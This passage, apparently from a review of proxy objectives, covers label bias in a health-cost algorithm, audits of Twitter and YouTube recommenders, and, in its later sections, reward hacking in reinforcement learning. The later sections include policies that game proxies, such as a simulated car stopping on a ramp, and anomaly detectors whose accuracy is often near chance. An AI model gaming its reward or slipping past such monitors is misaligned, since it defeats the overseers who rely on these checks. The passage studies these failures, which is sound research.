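The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. According to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study, the new model includes a prediction of how many chronic illnesses a patient will have in the next year. The 84% reduction is therefore in an outcome that is now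 part of the training label, much as Meta tested its recommender with the survey it had trained on. Blood pressure and laboratory results would provide more independent evidence. The experiment used existing data, and the researchers describe deployment as a goal for a future version.

The study was possible because the researchers had the scores, the inputs, the training objective and the patients' later health in one dataset. Claims data alone would have shown that the score predicted costs well. Outside auditors rarely get this much access, and those who study recommenders often have to rely on what users see on screen. Obermeyer and colleagues also had no confidentiality agreement limiting what they could publish. They could not release the patients' records, but they published an artificial dataset with similar statistical properties, which other researchers have since used.

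### Illness is not the same as benefit

The study shows who would have received extra help under another label, but not whether that help would have made them healthier. Someone with five well-controlled conditions may gain less from a dedicated nurse than someone with one condition that is worsening. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who benefit most is a question of cause and effect.

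The records cannot settle this question, because they do not show how unenrolled patients would have done in the programme. A health system could find out by taking patients whom the cost score ranks low and the health score ranks high, offering places to some of them at random, and comparing the later health of those who did and did not receive an offer. If the extra help did little for them, predicting illness instead of cost would make the selection fairer by one measure without making patients much healthier.

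### When a health label is also a proxy

Diagnoses also depend on access to care. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed someone with diabetes. Its scores are too low for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, when compared with a measure that also counts people whose blood tests show the disease. Including race does not correct this, because the model is accurately predicting an incomplete set of diagnoses.

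The same problem could affect the count of chronic conditions. If doctors miss more illness among Black patients, the real gap at the enrolment threshold is larger than 4.8 to 3.8, and a score trained on the count still ranks some of them too low. Blood tests help only for patients who have had them. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* warns that datasets can record an untested patient as healthy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines a related problem in models that use heart traces to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The true diagnosis may be known only for patients whom doctors chose to test, and that choice depends partly on clinical information missing from the trace. Evaluating a model only on tested patients can therefore misrepresent how well it will perform on all patients.

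In their *Nature* comment *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) use the Obermeyer study to argue that developers should write down how they think the data arose, for example how ethnicity affects access to care and how access affects cost. They concede that several causal models can fit the same data, so developers also need experiments and expert knowledge.

Such a model can also help developers choose the inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding an input can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the target worse. Suppose two patients each cost $10,000 last year, and only one lives next to a hospital. If living nearby makes people use more care but has little effect on their health, the nearby patient was probably less ill than the other. She is therefore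 likely to be healthier next year but to cost more. Including distance would improve the cost prediction but give the place to the patient who probably needs it less. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend dropping an input if it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the target in the other when the other inputs are held fixed. Developers need data on the target to apply this rule directly, and otherwise have to rely on assumptions about it.

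### Later audits of clinical scores

Obermeyer and others later wrote a guide for people who audit health algorithms. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a passage from the guide that distinguishes algorithms that aim at the right target but miss it for some groups from algorithms that aim at the wrong target. Obermeyer and his colleagues found the wrong target "far more common" in their own work, which is not an estimate of how common it is among all clinical algorithms.

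Some developers now check for this problem explicitly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which was tried out on models of hospital readmission, has users check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But it is still easy to fall into checking a model against its own label. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a study of Medicaid patients, tests its cost model for bias by comparing predicted and observed costs by race. That is the right check for planning an insurer's budget, but it is not enough if the insurer uses the predictions to decide who needs care, because the algorithm in the Obermeyer study would have roughly passed it.

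*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a tool meant to make biased labels easier to find. Its developers tested it on the three labels from the Obermeyer study and report that it can identify the least biased one from only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. This is useful if larger samples are hard to get, but the developers already knew which label the earlier study favoured. AEquity also needs a better label to choose from, which a health system with only claims data may not have.

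Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, went back to the artificial dataset and converted the cost score into a prediction of the number of chronic conditions. They used part of the data to group patients with similar characteristics, giving most weight to those that predict illness, and measured the average error in each group on separate data. They found no detectable average error across all patients, because the score predicted too little illness for the sickest third of the sample and too much for the rest, and the two errors cancelled out.

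Black patients were over-represented in that third, and even within it the error differed between Black and White patients. These two effects need separating because the first can produce a racial gap on its own. Suppose the score predicts one condition too few for everyone in the sickest third and half a condition too many for everyone else, so that the average error across all patients is zero. If half of all Black patients are in the sickest third, their average error is a quarter of a condition too few, even though the error is the same for equally ill Black and White patients. Correcting the predictions for very sick patients of every race would remove this gap, but not a gap between equally ill Black and White patients. The artificial records may not reproduce every local pattern in the real ones, so the error sizes measured on them are less certain than the gap in the original study.

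Modenesi and colleagues also audited APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. Death is a much more direct label than cost, but in a low-risk group containing half of the stays with a prediction, the predicted death rate was more than twice the actual one. To fix this, the developers would need to recalibrate the score to match recorded deaths rather than change the label.

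## Twitter and YouTube: comparing a recommender with a simpler rule

Outside auditors who see only what appears on users' screens can compare a recommender with a simpler rule by collecting what each would show the same person. Two audits did this in 2023 and reached different conclusions. On Twitter, the ranking algorithm chose angrier tweets than a list of the newest tweets did, and people were less keen on the political tweets it chose than on those in the list. On YouTube, automated viewers that first copied real people's viewing and then followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than those people did.

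### Twitter's ranking against the newest tweets

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes. Users could switch to a timeline that listed tweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used this timeline as the baseline policy in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

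The researchers recruited participants in February 2023 through CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to be adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension hid the page while collecting the first ten tweets of each person's personalised timeline. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. On average, about two of the ten tweets appeared in both timelines. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, which took about half an hour and paid $10. They could take part once in each of four periods, and the final data contain 1,730 responses from 806 people.

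For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how strongly they felt the same four emotions themselves. If they considered the tweet political, they also reported whether it was hostile to the author's opponents and whether it changed how they felt about the Left and the Right. To measure stated preference (what people say they want), the survey asked participants whether they wanted to be shown tweets like this one when they use Twitter. They could answer yes, no or indifferent.

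Before collecting data, Milli and colleagues publicly registered five hypotheses, four further questions and their method of analysis, which makes it hard to pick favourable outcomes afterwards. They also list where they departed from the plan. They changed recruitment site, let people take part more than once, and stopped at about 1,700 responses instead of 2,000 because they reached their budget. They also had to reduce the five-point answers about hostility to yes or no because of a mistake in the survey. These changes are unlikely to have favoured either timeline, because every participant rated both.

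The table shows how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the newest ones. Differences are measured in standard deviations of participants' average answers for the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 | – |
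| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

All these differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The researchers had hypothesised that the algorithm would make readers happier and less angry, but readers felt more of all four emotions. They also asked GPT-4, a language model, to judge the tweets' content, and its answers led to similar conclusions.

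The analysis counts every non-political tweet as not hostile, so the hostility figure depends partly on how many tweets are political. Suppose three in ten tweets are political in one timeline and six in ten in another, and a third of the political tweets in each are hostile. The second timeline then has twice as much measured hostility, although its political tweets are no more hostile. The figures for anger among political tweets do not have this problem.

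Experiments inside Twitter had already shown that people spend more time on the service with the algorithm than with the chronological timeline. The audit's results for political tweets therefore fit the pattern of a rising proxy and a falling target measure, although the two were measured on different users. Stated preference rose slightly across all tweets, so that average alone would have hidden the fall for political tweets. The algorithm probably found non-political tweets that people liked better, so engagement seems to be a poor proxy mainly for politics.

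A separate audit by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, also found that the algorithm favoured emotional and toxic tweets over other tweets from the accounts people followed.

### Why engagement and values can differ

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured what people want without asking them to rate posts. They surveyed the basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, of 715 American X users and compared them with the values a language model identified in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm promoted from among these had a slight negative correlation with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats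 (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may be part of the reason. The posts that users liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Users who reply to posts they disagree with may therefore see more posts they disagree with.

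If this explanation is right, X could improve its proxy by giving replies less weight. But the evidence about replies is thin. The researchers analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagements were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

### A timeline ranked by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a third policy. For each participant, they took the roughly 20 tweets that the participant had rated, scored each answer as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten with the highest scores. They did not need the weighting that Bing used on its logs because they had an answer for every tweet.

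This timeline was built to have the highest stated preference, so the other outcomes are more informative. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's timeline, was less partisan and hostile, and left readers feeling happier. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from having fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about equally common in both timelines, and this one had fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the timelines.

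A platform that ranked posts by these answers might therefore show people more of what they already believe. It would still be giving users what they say they want, but that is a separate target from what is good for political debate.

Breaking ties between tweets differently may avoid this problem. Because there were only three possible answers, many tweets had the same score, and the researchers first ordered these at random. When they instead simulated breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline contained much less hostile content and no longer increased people's exposure to their own side. The simulation was not part of the registered plan, and it drew from a pool of only about 20 tweets, half of them selected for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool, which might include civil tweets from the other side.

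### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Critics have often accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme videos. Viewing records alone cannot settle this, because they do not show what people would have watched without the recommendations. A bot, a program that operates an account automatically, can click only on recommendations and record where they lead, but this does not show what a real viewer with the same history would have chosen.

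*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined real viewing histories with bots. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers selected 125 histories of 120 videos each, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist news and 93 from light, medium and heavy viewers of far-right news. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the sample, so a random selection would have contained too few.

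The experiment works as follows:

1. In the learning phase, four bots with separate accounts watch the first 60 videos of the same person's history. YouTube therefore has the same information about all four.
2. In the observation phase, the control bot continues with the person's next 60 videos. The other three choose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one takes a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one takes a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.
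3. The researchers score each video by the political leaning of its channel, then subtract the score for a rule-following bot from the score for the control bot:

preference = y_user − y_rule.

A score of zero is the political centre, and positive scores are to the right. Suppose, with invented figures, that the control bot's videos average 0.15 and the sidebar bot's average 0.06. The person's viewing is then 0.09 further to the right than that of someone with the same history who took the top recommendation. The researchers attribute this difference to the person's own preferences. If the recommender were pushing people to the right of what they would choose themselves, the difference would be negative.

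For centrist viewers the differences were small. For viewers of far-right news, all three rules led to less partisan videos than the person had actually watched, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers. Following the homepage gave the most moderate results, and choosing at random from the sidebar gave the least moderate. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

People who watch several far-right videos in a row tend to watch more of them afterwards. This could be because YouTube responds by recommending more, or because they have become more interested. After runs of three or four such videos, people's viewing was more partisan than the bots', which supports the second explanation.

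The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone loses interest. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, whether the bot had started with 30 videos or 120. The homepage became neutral on average after about 30 centrist videos, but it adjusted more slowly after the longer history, and a few far-right recommendations remained after 90.

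Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating influence. They limit this conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce recommendations of harmful content. They cannot tell from their data whether earlier accusations were justified.

### How both audits can be right

The Twitter audit compares two rankings for the same user, while the YouTube audit compares different ways of using the same recommender. The YouTube audit cannot show whether another recommender would serve people better, because none of its bots received recommendations from one.

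The audits also measure different outcomes. A politically moderate channel can still make videos that viewers regret watching, and the YouTube audit used bots, which could not measure regret. YouTube could therefore be recommending videos that are moderate but unsatisfying. Similarly, a Twitter user with moderate views can write an angry tweet.

The comparison is still useful, because operators can easily confuse a bad proxy with a change in their users. Suppose a video service finds that its viewers watch more partisan videos in October than they did in June. The cause may be a November election, a change in the viewers' interests, or the recommender. The viewing records look the same in each case. Bots that copy the viewers' histories can show whether the recommendations are more or less partisan than what the viewers watch.

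A gap between engagement and stated preference is more direct evidence of a poor proxy than any trend in what people watch, because it is harder to explain by changing tastes. In the Twitter audit, the same people rated tweets from both timelines in one sitting, so an election or a new interest would have affected both sets of answers. Apart from chance and errors in the answers, the difference between the two sets must come from how the tweets were selected.

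### Choosing a baseline policy

A chronological timeline is not neutral, because it favours accounts that post often and depends on whom people follow. The algorithm may have influenced whom they follow by showing them some accounts and not others. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their baseline.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off did not significantly change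 these opinions.

People who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off therefore does not undo its influence, because people keep following the accounts it introduced them to. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since users had to opt in to the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

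The algorithm had probably already influenced the baseline in the Twitter audit too. If it had led people to follow angrier accounts, their chronological timelines would also have become angrier, and the measured difference of 0.47 would understate its full effect. Other differences between the feeds complicate the comparison. On X, for example, news organisations accounted for 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one.

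The best baseline depends on the question. The chronological timeline is a good baseline for finding out what the algorithm adds to people's own choice of accounts, and it was a real option for users. An operator checking an update should compare it with the previous version. The timeline ranked by stated preference gives some idea of how good a feed could be, which the other two baselines do not. Using several baselines also guards against the peculiarities of any one. Twitter's algorithm chose more hostile tweets than both the chronological timeline and the one ranked by stated preference, so the result does not depend only on which tweets were newest.

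### Are survey answers better than clicks?

Stated preference is also a proxy. Economists often give more weight to what people do than to what they say, because answers may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think researchers want to hear. Participants in the Twitter audit also answered questions about roughly 20 tweets, and may have become tired or careless. The researchers removed responses that failed attention checks, but they cannot rule out that fatigue or carelessness affected the rest.

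Many such errors affect both timelines equally, so they cancel out in the comparison. Someone who says no to every political tweet lowers both scores. Showing the tweets in random order also spreads the effect of fatigue across both timelines. However, an error that depends on the content does not cancel out. If people enjoy angry tweets but do not like to admit it, they will more often say no to the algorithm's political tweets, and the audit would find a fall in stated preference even if people were satisfied.

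The best reply to this objection is evidence about users' behaviour. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can make users more likely to keep using a service. This would be surprising if people answered only with what they think they ought to say. But retention is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction, and the experts' agreement is weaker evidence than published experiments would be.

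The way researchers ask people about their preferences also affects the answer. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what people wanted to see. Participants were neutral between such a feed and a standard one only 22% of the time. They had strong opinions both for and against it more often than with feeds they had specified in a structured form. Interviews seem to work well for people with distinct preferences that they would otherwise fail to express, but they can also go wrong. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, finds that ranking by stated preference is a promising complement to ranking by engagement.

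### What bots cannot imitate

No real viewer clicks on the top recommendation 60 times in a row. The bots also watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to a limit of ten minutes, and got through several months of viewing in two or three days. YouTube may respond differently to accounts that behave like this. But the control bot watched at the same speed, so speed should create a difference between the bots only if its effect depends on what they watch.

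A more serious objection is that people choose selectively from what a recommender offers. Suppose the sidebar contains 27 moderate videos and three extreme ones. A bot that picks at random chooses an extreme video 10% of the time, while a viewer drawn to extreme videos may choose one every time. YouTube then learns from these choices and may offer more of them next time. The subtraction attributes the whole difference to the viewer's preferences, even though the viewer could pick those videos from the sidebar only because YouTube put them there.

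The control bot's history has a similar problem, because the real person watched those videos on YouTube, where recommendations probably influenced some of the choices. A better baseline for measuring the total effect of recommendations would be the same person's viewing on a version of YouTube without them, but outsiders cannot switch them off for real users. The bots provide good evidence against the simpler claim that YouTube leads passive viewers to extreme videos, but less evidence about viewers who are looking for such videos.

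### Re-ranking real users' feeds

Browser extensions now let outside researchers change what real users see without the platform's help. Unlike in the Twitter audit, people in these experiments use the new feed for days or months. The experiments focus on affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters), so their target may not be one the platform shares.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between the parties. After three days without changes, it moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer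 such posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder than theirs. Both effects were only just statistically significant. People who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while reading, but not in a survey after the experiment.

An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports no significant changes in time spent, likes or reposts. Each measure moved in the direction the researchers expected, and they note that a larger study might detect a difference.

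*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,386 people over six months. It tested five new rankings at the same time on Facebook, X and Reddit. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts that challenge stereotypes about the parties, or posts likely to interest both sides. The table shows the average effects of all five.

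| Outcome | Change against the platforms' own ranking |
|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Users' rating of their experience | −0.038 standard deviations |

The polarisation result is significant only at the 5% level, and with ten registered main outcomes it could be a chance finding. It is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues also found a reduction. The two effects are less similar in size than they look, because they measure different things. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points, but partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The 2.1 points in Piccardi and colleagues' shorter experiment measures only warmth towards the other party.

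Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation from switching X's algorithm on or off, and earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found none from switching to a chronological feed. These results are compatible with the re-ranking experiments, because switching the whole algorithm changes many kinds of posts at once, while re-ranking targets the posts most likely to cause hostility. The evidence so far suggests that a feed can affect how people feel about the other party, but only slightly.

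The results for engagement are less consistent. If each platform's ranking already maximised the time people spend, any other ranking should reduce it. Time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds a day on X. X's ranking may therefore have been poor at maximising even time spent, at least for these desktop users. Stray and colleagues conclude that some changes could benefit both society and the business.

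The rankings also differed in how they affected users' experience. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but lowered the rating by 0.068. Moving constructive posts up and toxic posts down reduced polarisation by almost as much (0.042) and did not significantly lower the rating, so it looks like the better of the two.

The experiments changed feeds only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. They also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, which gave everybody else no new reason to post differently. Politicians, journalists and other popular accounts might post more constructively to reach their audience if a platform introduced one of these rankings for all users. Stray and colleagues expect the effect on polarisation to be larger in that case. But people would also have a reason to write posts that the classifier rates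 as constructive even though they aren't.

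## Simulated traffic and epidemic control: detection without the true reward

Surveys, diagnoses and retention rates all measure the target imperfectly, so it is hard to know how often a check based on them is wrong. In a simulation, researchers can write the target as a formula, train a system on a different formula, and test whether a monitor can detect the harm without access to the target. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) did this in simulations of traffic and an epidemic.

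Their systems use reinforcement learning. At each step, a neural network takes the current situation as input and outputs an action, and the simulator returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the network to maximise the total reward. The true reward is the formula for the target. Training does not use it, but the researchers can calculate it afterwards for any policy.

### Four simulators and nine proxies

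Pan and colleagues trained networks in four simulators:

- In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. On one road, cars merge from a ramp. On another, the lanes narrow from four to two to one.
- In the epidemic simulator, based on data from Austin, Texas, the policy sees each day's test results and raises, lowers or keeps the current level of social distancing rules. There are five levels.
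- In the glucose simulator, the policy decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- In Riverraid, an old Atari game, the policy flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

The researchers built nine proxies with three kinds of error. A proxy with the wrong weights contains the right quantities but gives one of them too much or too little importance. A proxy with the wrong concept uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, or leaves a quantity out. A proxy with the wrong scope covers only part of the area or period that matters. For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

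| Simulator | Error | Proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Weights | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Concept | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Weights | Penalises harm to health too little | No |
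| Epidemic | Concept | Ignores political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Weights | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Concept | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Glucose | Concept | Health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

Longer training and finer control over actions can also make a system more capable. In Riverraid, with the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after a period in which both rewards rose. In one traffic test, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same, so anyone monitoring only the proxy would have missed the decline.

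Whether these results count as failures depends on the target the researchers chose. In the epidemic simulator, the larger network tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it includes a penalty for the political damage caused by imposing rules before people see signs of illness. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger network.

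The glucose result is even more debatable, because many patients would accept a higher cost for a lower risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin, and the true reward measures the patient's expected cost. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

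### The car that stops on the ramp

The highway merge is a clearer failure. The target is short commutes with little acceleration, and the proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Smaller networks merge their car onto the highway, which slows traffic a little, while larger networks stop it on the ramp. The highway cars then do not have to make room, so average speed rises even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

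Suppose, with invented figures, that ten cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to travel.

| | The car merges | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 19.5 m/s | 22.7 m/s |
| Average travel time after ten minutes | 52 seconds | 91 seconds and rising |

A stopped car can lower the average speed by no more than its own share, but it can raise the average travel time without limit. Ten of the eleven drivers arrive sooner, so even the median travel time would improve.

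Pan and colleagues call an abrupt change of this kind a phase transition. Above a certain size, the network adopts a different strategy, the proxy jumps and the true reward drops. An operator could not predict this by extending the trend from smaller networks. Installing a larger model with the same objective may therefore lead to harmful behaviour that the old model never showed.

The proxies were not obviously bad, either. The correlation between proxy and true reward was usually strongly positive, even where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. The researchers measured it for networks early in training and for networks at their highest proxy reward. The only negative correlation was between speed and the true reward on the merging road.

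Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically how a policy can change suddenly. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each corner is a policy that never chooses at random. Training on a proxy moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the target. A small change in the proxy can also make a different corner the best by that proxy, so the trained policy jumps there.

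In their experiments, the target peaked and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They used small artificial worlds with randomly generated rewards, so this percentage is not an estimate for real systems. They also calculated policies with a standard algorithm instead of training neural networks, so their explanation applies to Pan and colleagues' larger networks only by analogy.

### Polynomaly: comparing actions with a trusted policy

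Because phase transitions happen with little warning, Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly, in which a monitor has to recognise bad policies without seeing the true reward. The monitor can use a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not the best possible. The researchers used a small or medium-sized network as the trusted policy, because networks of these sizes did reasonably well without reward hacking.

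Their detectors work as follows:

1. The unknown policy controls the simulator for five runs in traffic or 32 in the epidemic.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, and every step in the epidemic, the detector records how likely the unknown policy was to take each action. It also calculates how likely the trusted policy would have been to take each action in the same situation.
3. It measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
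4. It combines the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). A high score marks the policy as suspicious.

Let P and Q be the two sets of probabilities and M their average, (P + Q)/2. The detectors use two distances:

Jensen–Shannon = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

Hellinger = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)².

Both distances are zero when the policies agree. As an invented example, suppose the trusted policy has a 10% probability of raising restrictions, 80% of keeping them unchanged and 10% of lowering them, while the unknown policy's probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%. The Jensen–Shannon distance is then about 0.22 and the Hellinger distance about 0.24.

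The choice between mean and range can matter more than the choice of distance. Suppose a policy agrees with the trusted one on 190 of 200 days and is at a distance of 0.9 from it on the other ten. Its mean distance is 0.045, but its range is 0.9. A policy at a distance of 0.1 every day has a higher mean and a range of zero.

To test the detectors, one of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with the other policies' true rewards. They left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier. The table gives the probability that a detector scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one. Random guessing would give 50%.

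| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed for commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing lanes, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, no political cost | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

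Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the task where larger networks stop their car on the ramp, both detectors based on the mean did little better than guessing. Using the range worked much better on the epidemic task, perhaps because the larger networks behaved differently mainly on the few days when they tightened the rules early. An operator would have to choose a detector before knowing which kind of failure to expect.

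The good scores are also based on few policies. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies give only 21 pairs to compare, so 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. On the first task, all three detectors reached 0.824, the same score as flagging all ten policies without looking at them.

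Pan and colleagues reported these results in 2022 and presented the detectors as a starting point. Later researchers have used the same simulators to prevent reward hacking during training, and their theory suggests why comparing actions can fail.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

Operators would not need a detector if raising the proxy could never lower the target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that such proxies hardly exist. They call a proxy and a target hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

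V_proxy(π) < V_proxy(π′) and V_target(π) > V_target(π′).

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth two points together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room. If two cleaning plans then have different proxy scores, the scores differ by at least one point, and the omitted kitchen can offset at most one point.

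That proxy stops being safe if the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. If it cleans the attic 60% of the time and no other room, it scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the target. If it cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time, it scores 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the target. The worse policy therefore gets the higher proxy score.

The general result follows from the way rewards add up. If R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and F_π(s, a) is how often policy π takes that action there, then

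V(π) = Σ R(s, a) F_π(s, a).

A policy's expected total reward is a linear function of its visit counts F_π. If policies can choose actions at random, the counts can be changed slightly in any direction the environment permits. Unless the proxy and target increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the target does, and a reward that is the same for every policy.

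Skalse and colleagues prove that other safe pairs exist for any finite list of policies. An operator choosing among five versions of a recommender may therefore have a safe proxy, but can confirm this only by learning how the target ranks those five. The definition is also strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks just two policies in the wrong order, even if training would never move from one to the other. Nearly all the proxies in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments were probably hackable in this sense, yet the target fell in only about a fifth of cases.

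### Why visited situations can reveal more than actions

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker definition that depends on a baseline policy. A proxy qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward (r > 0) across the situations and actions that occur under the baseline. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on this proxy achieves a lower true reward than the baseline.

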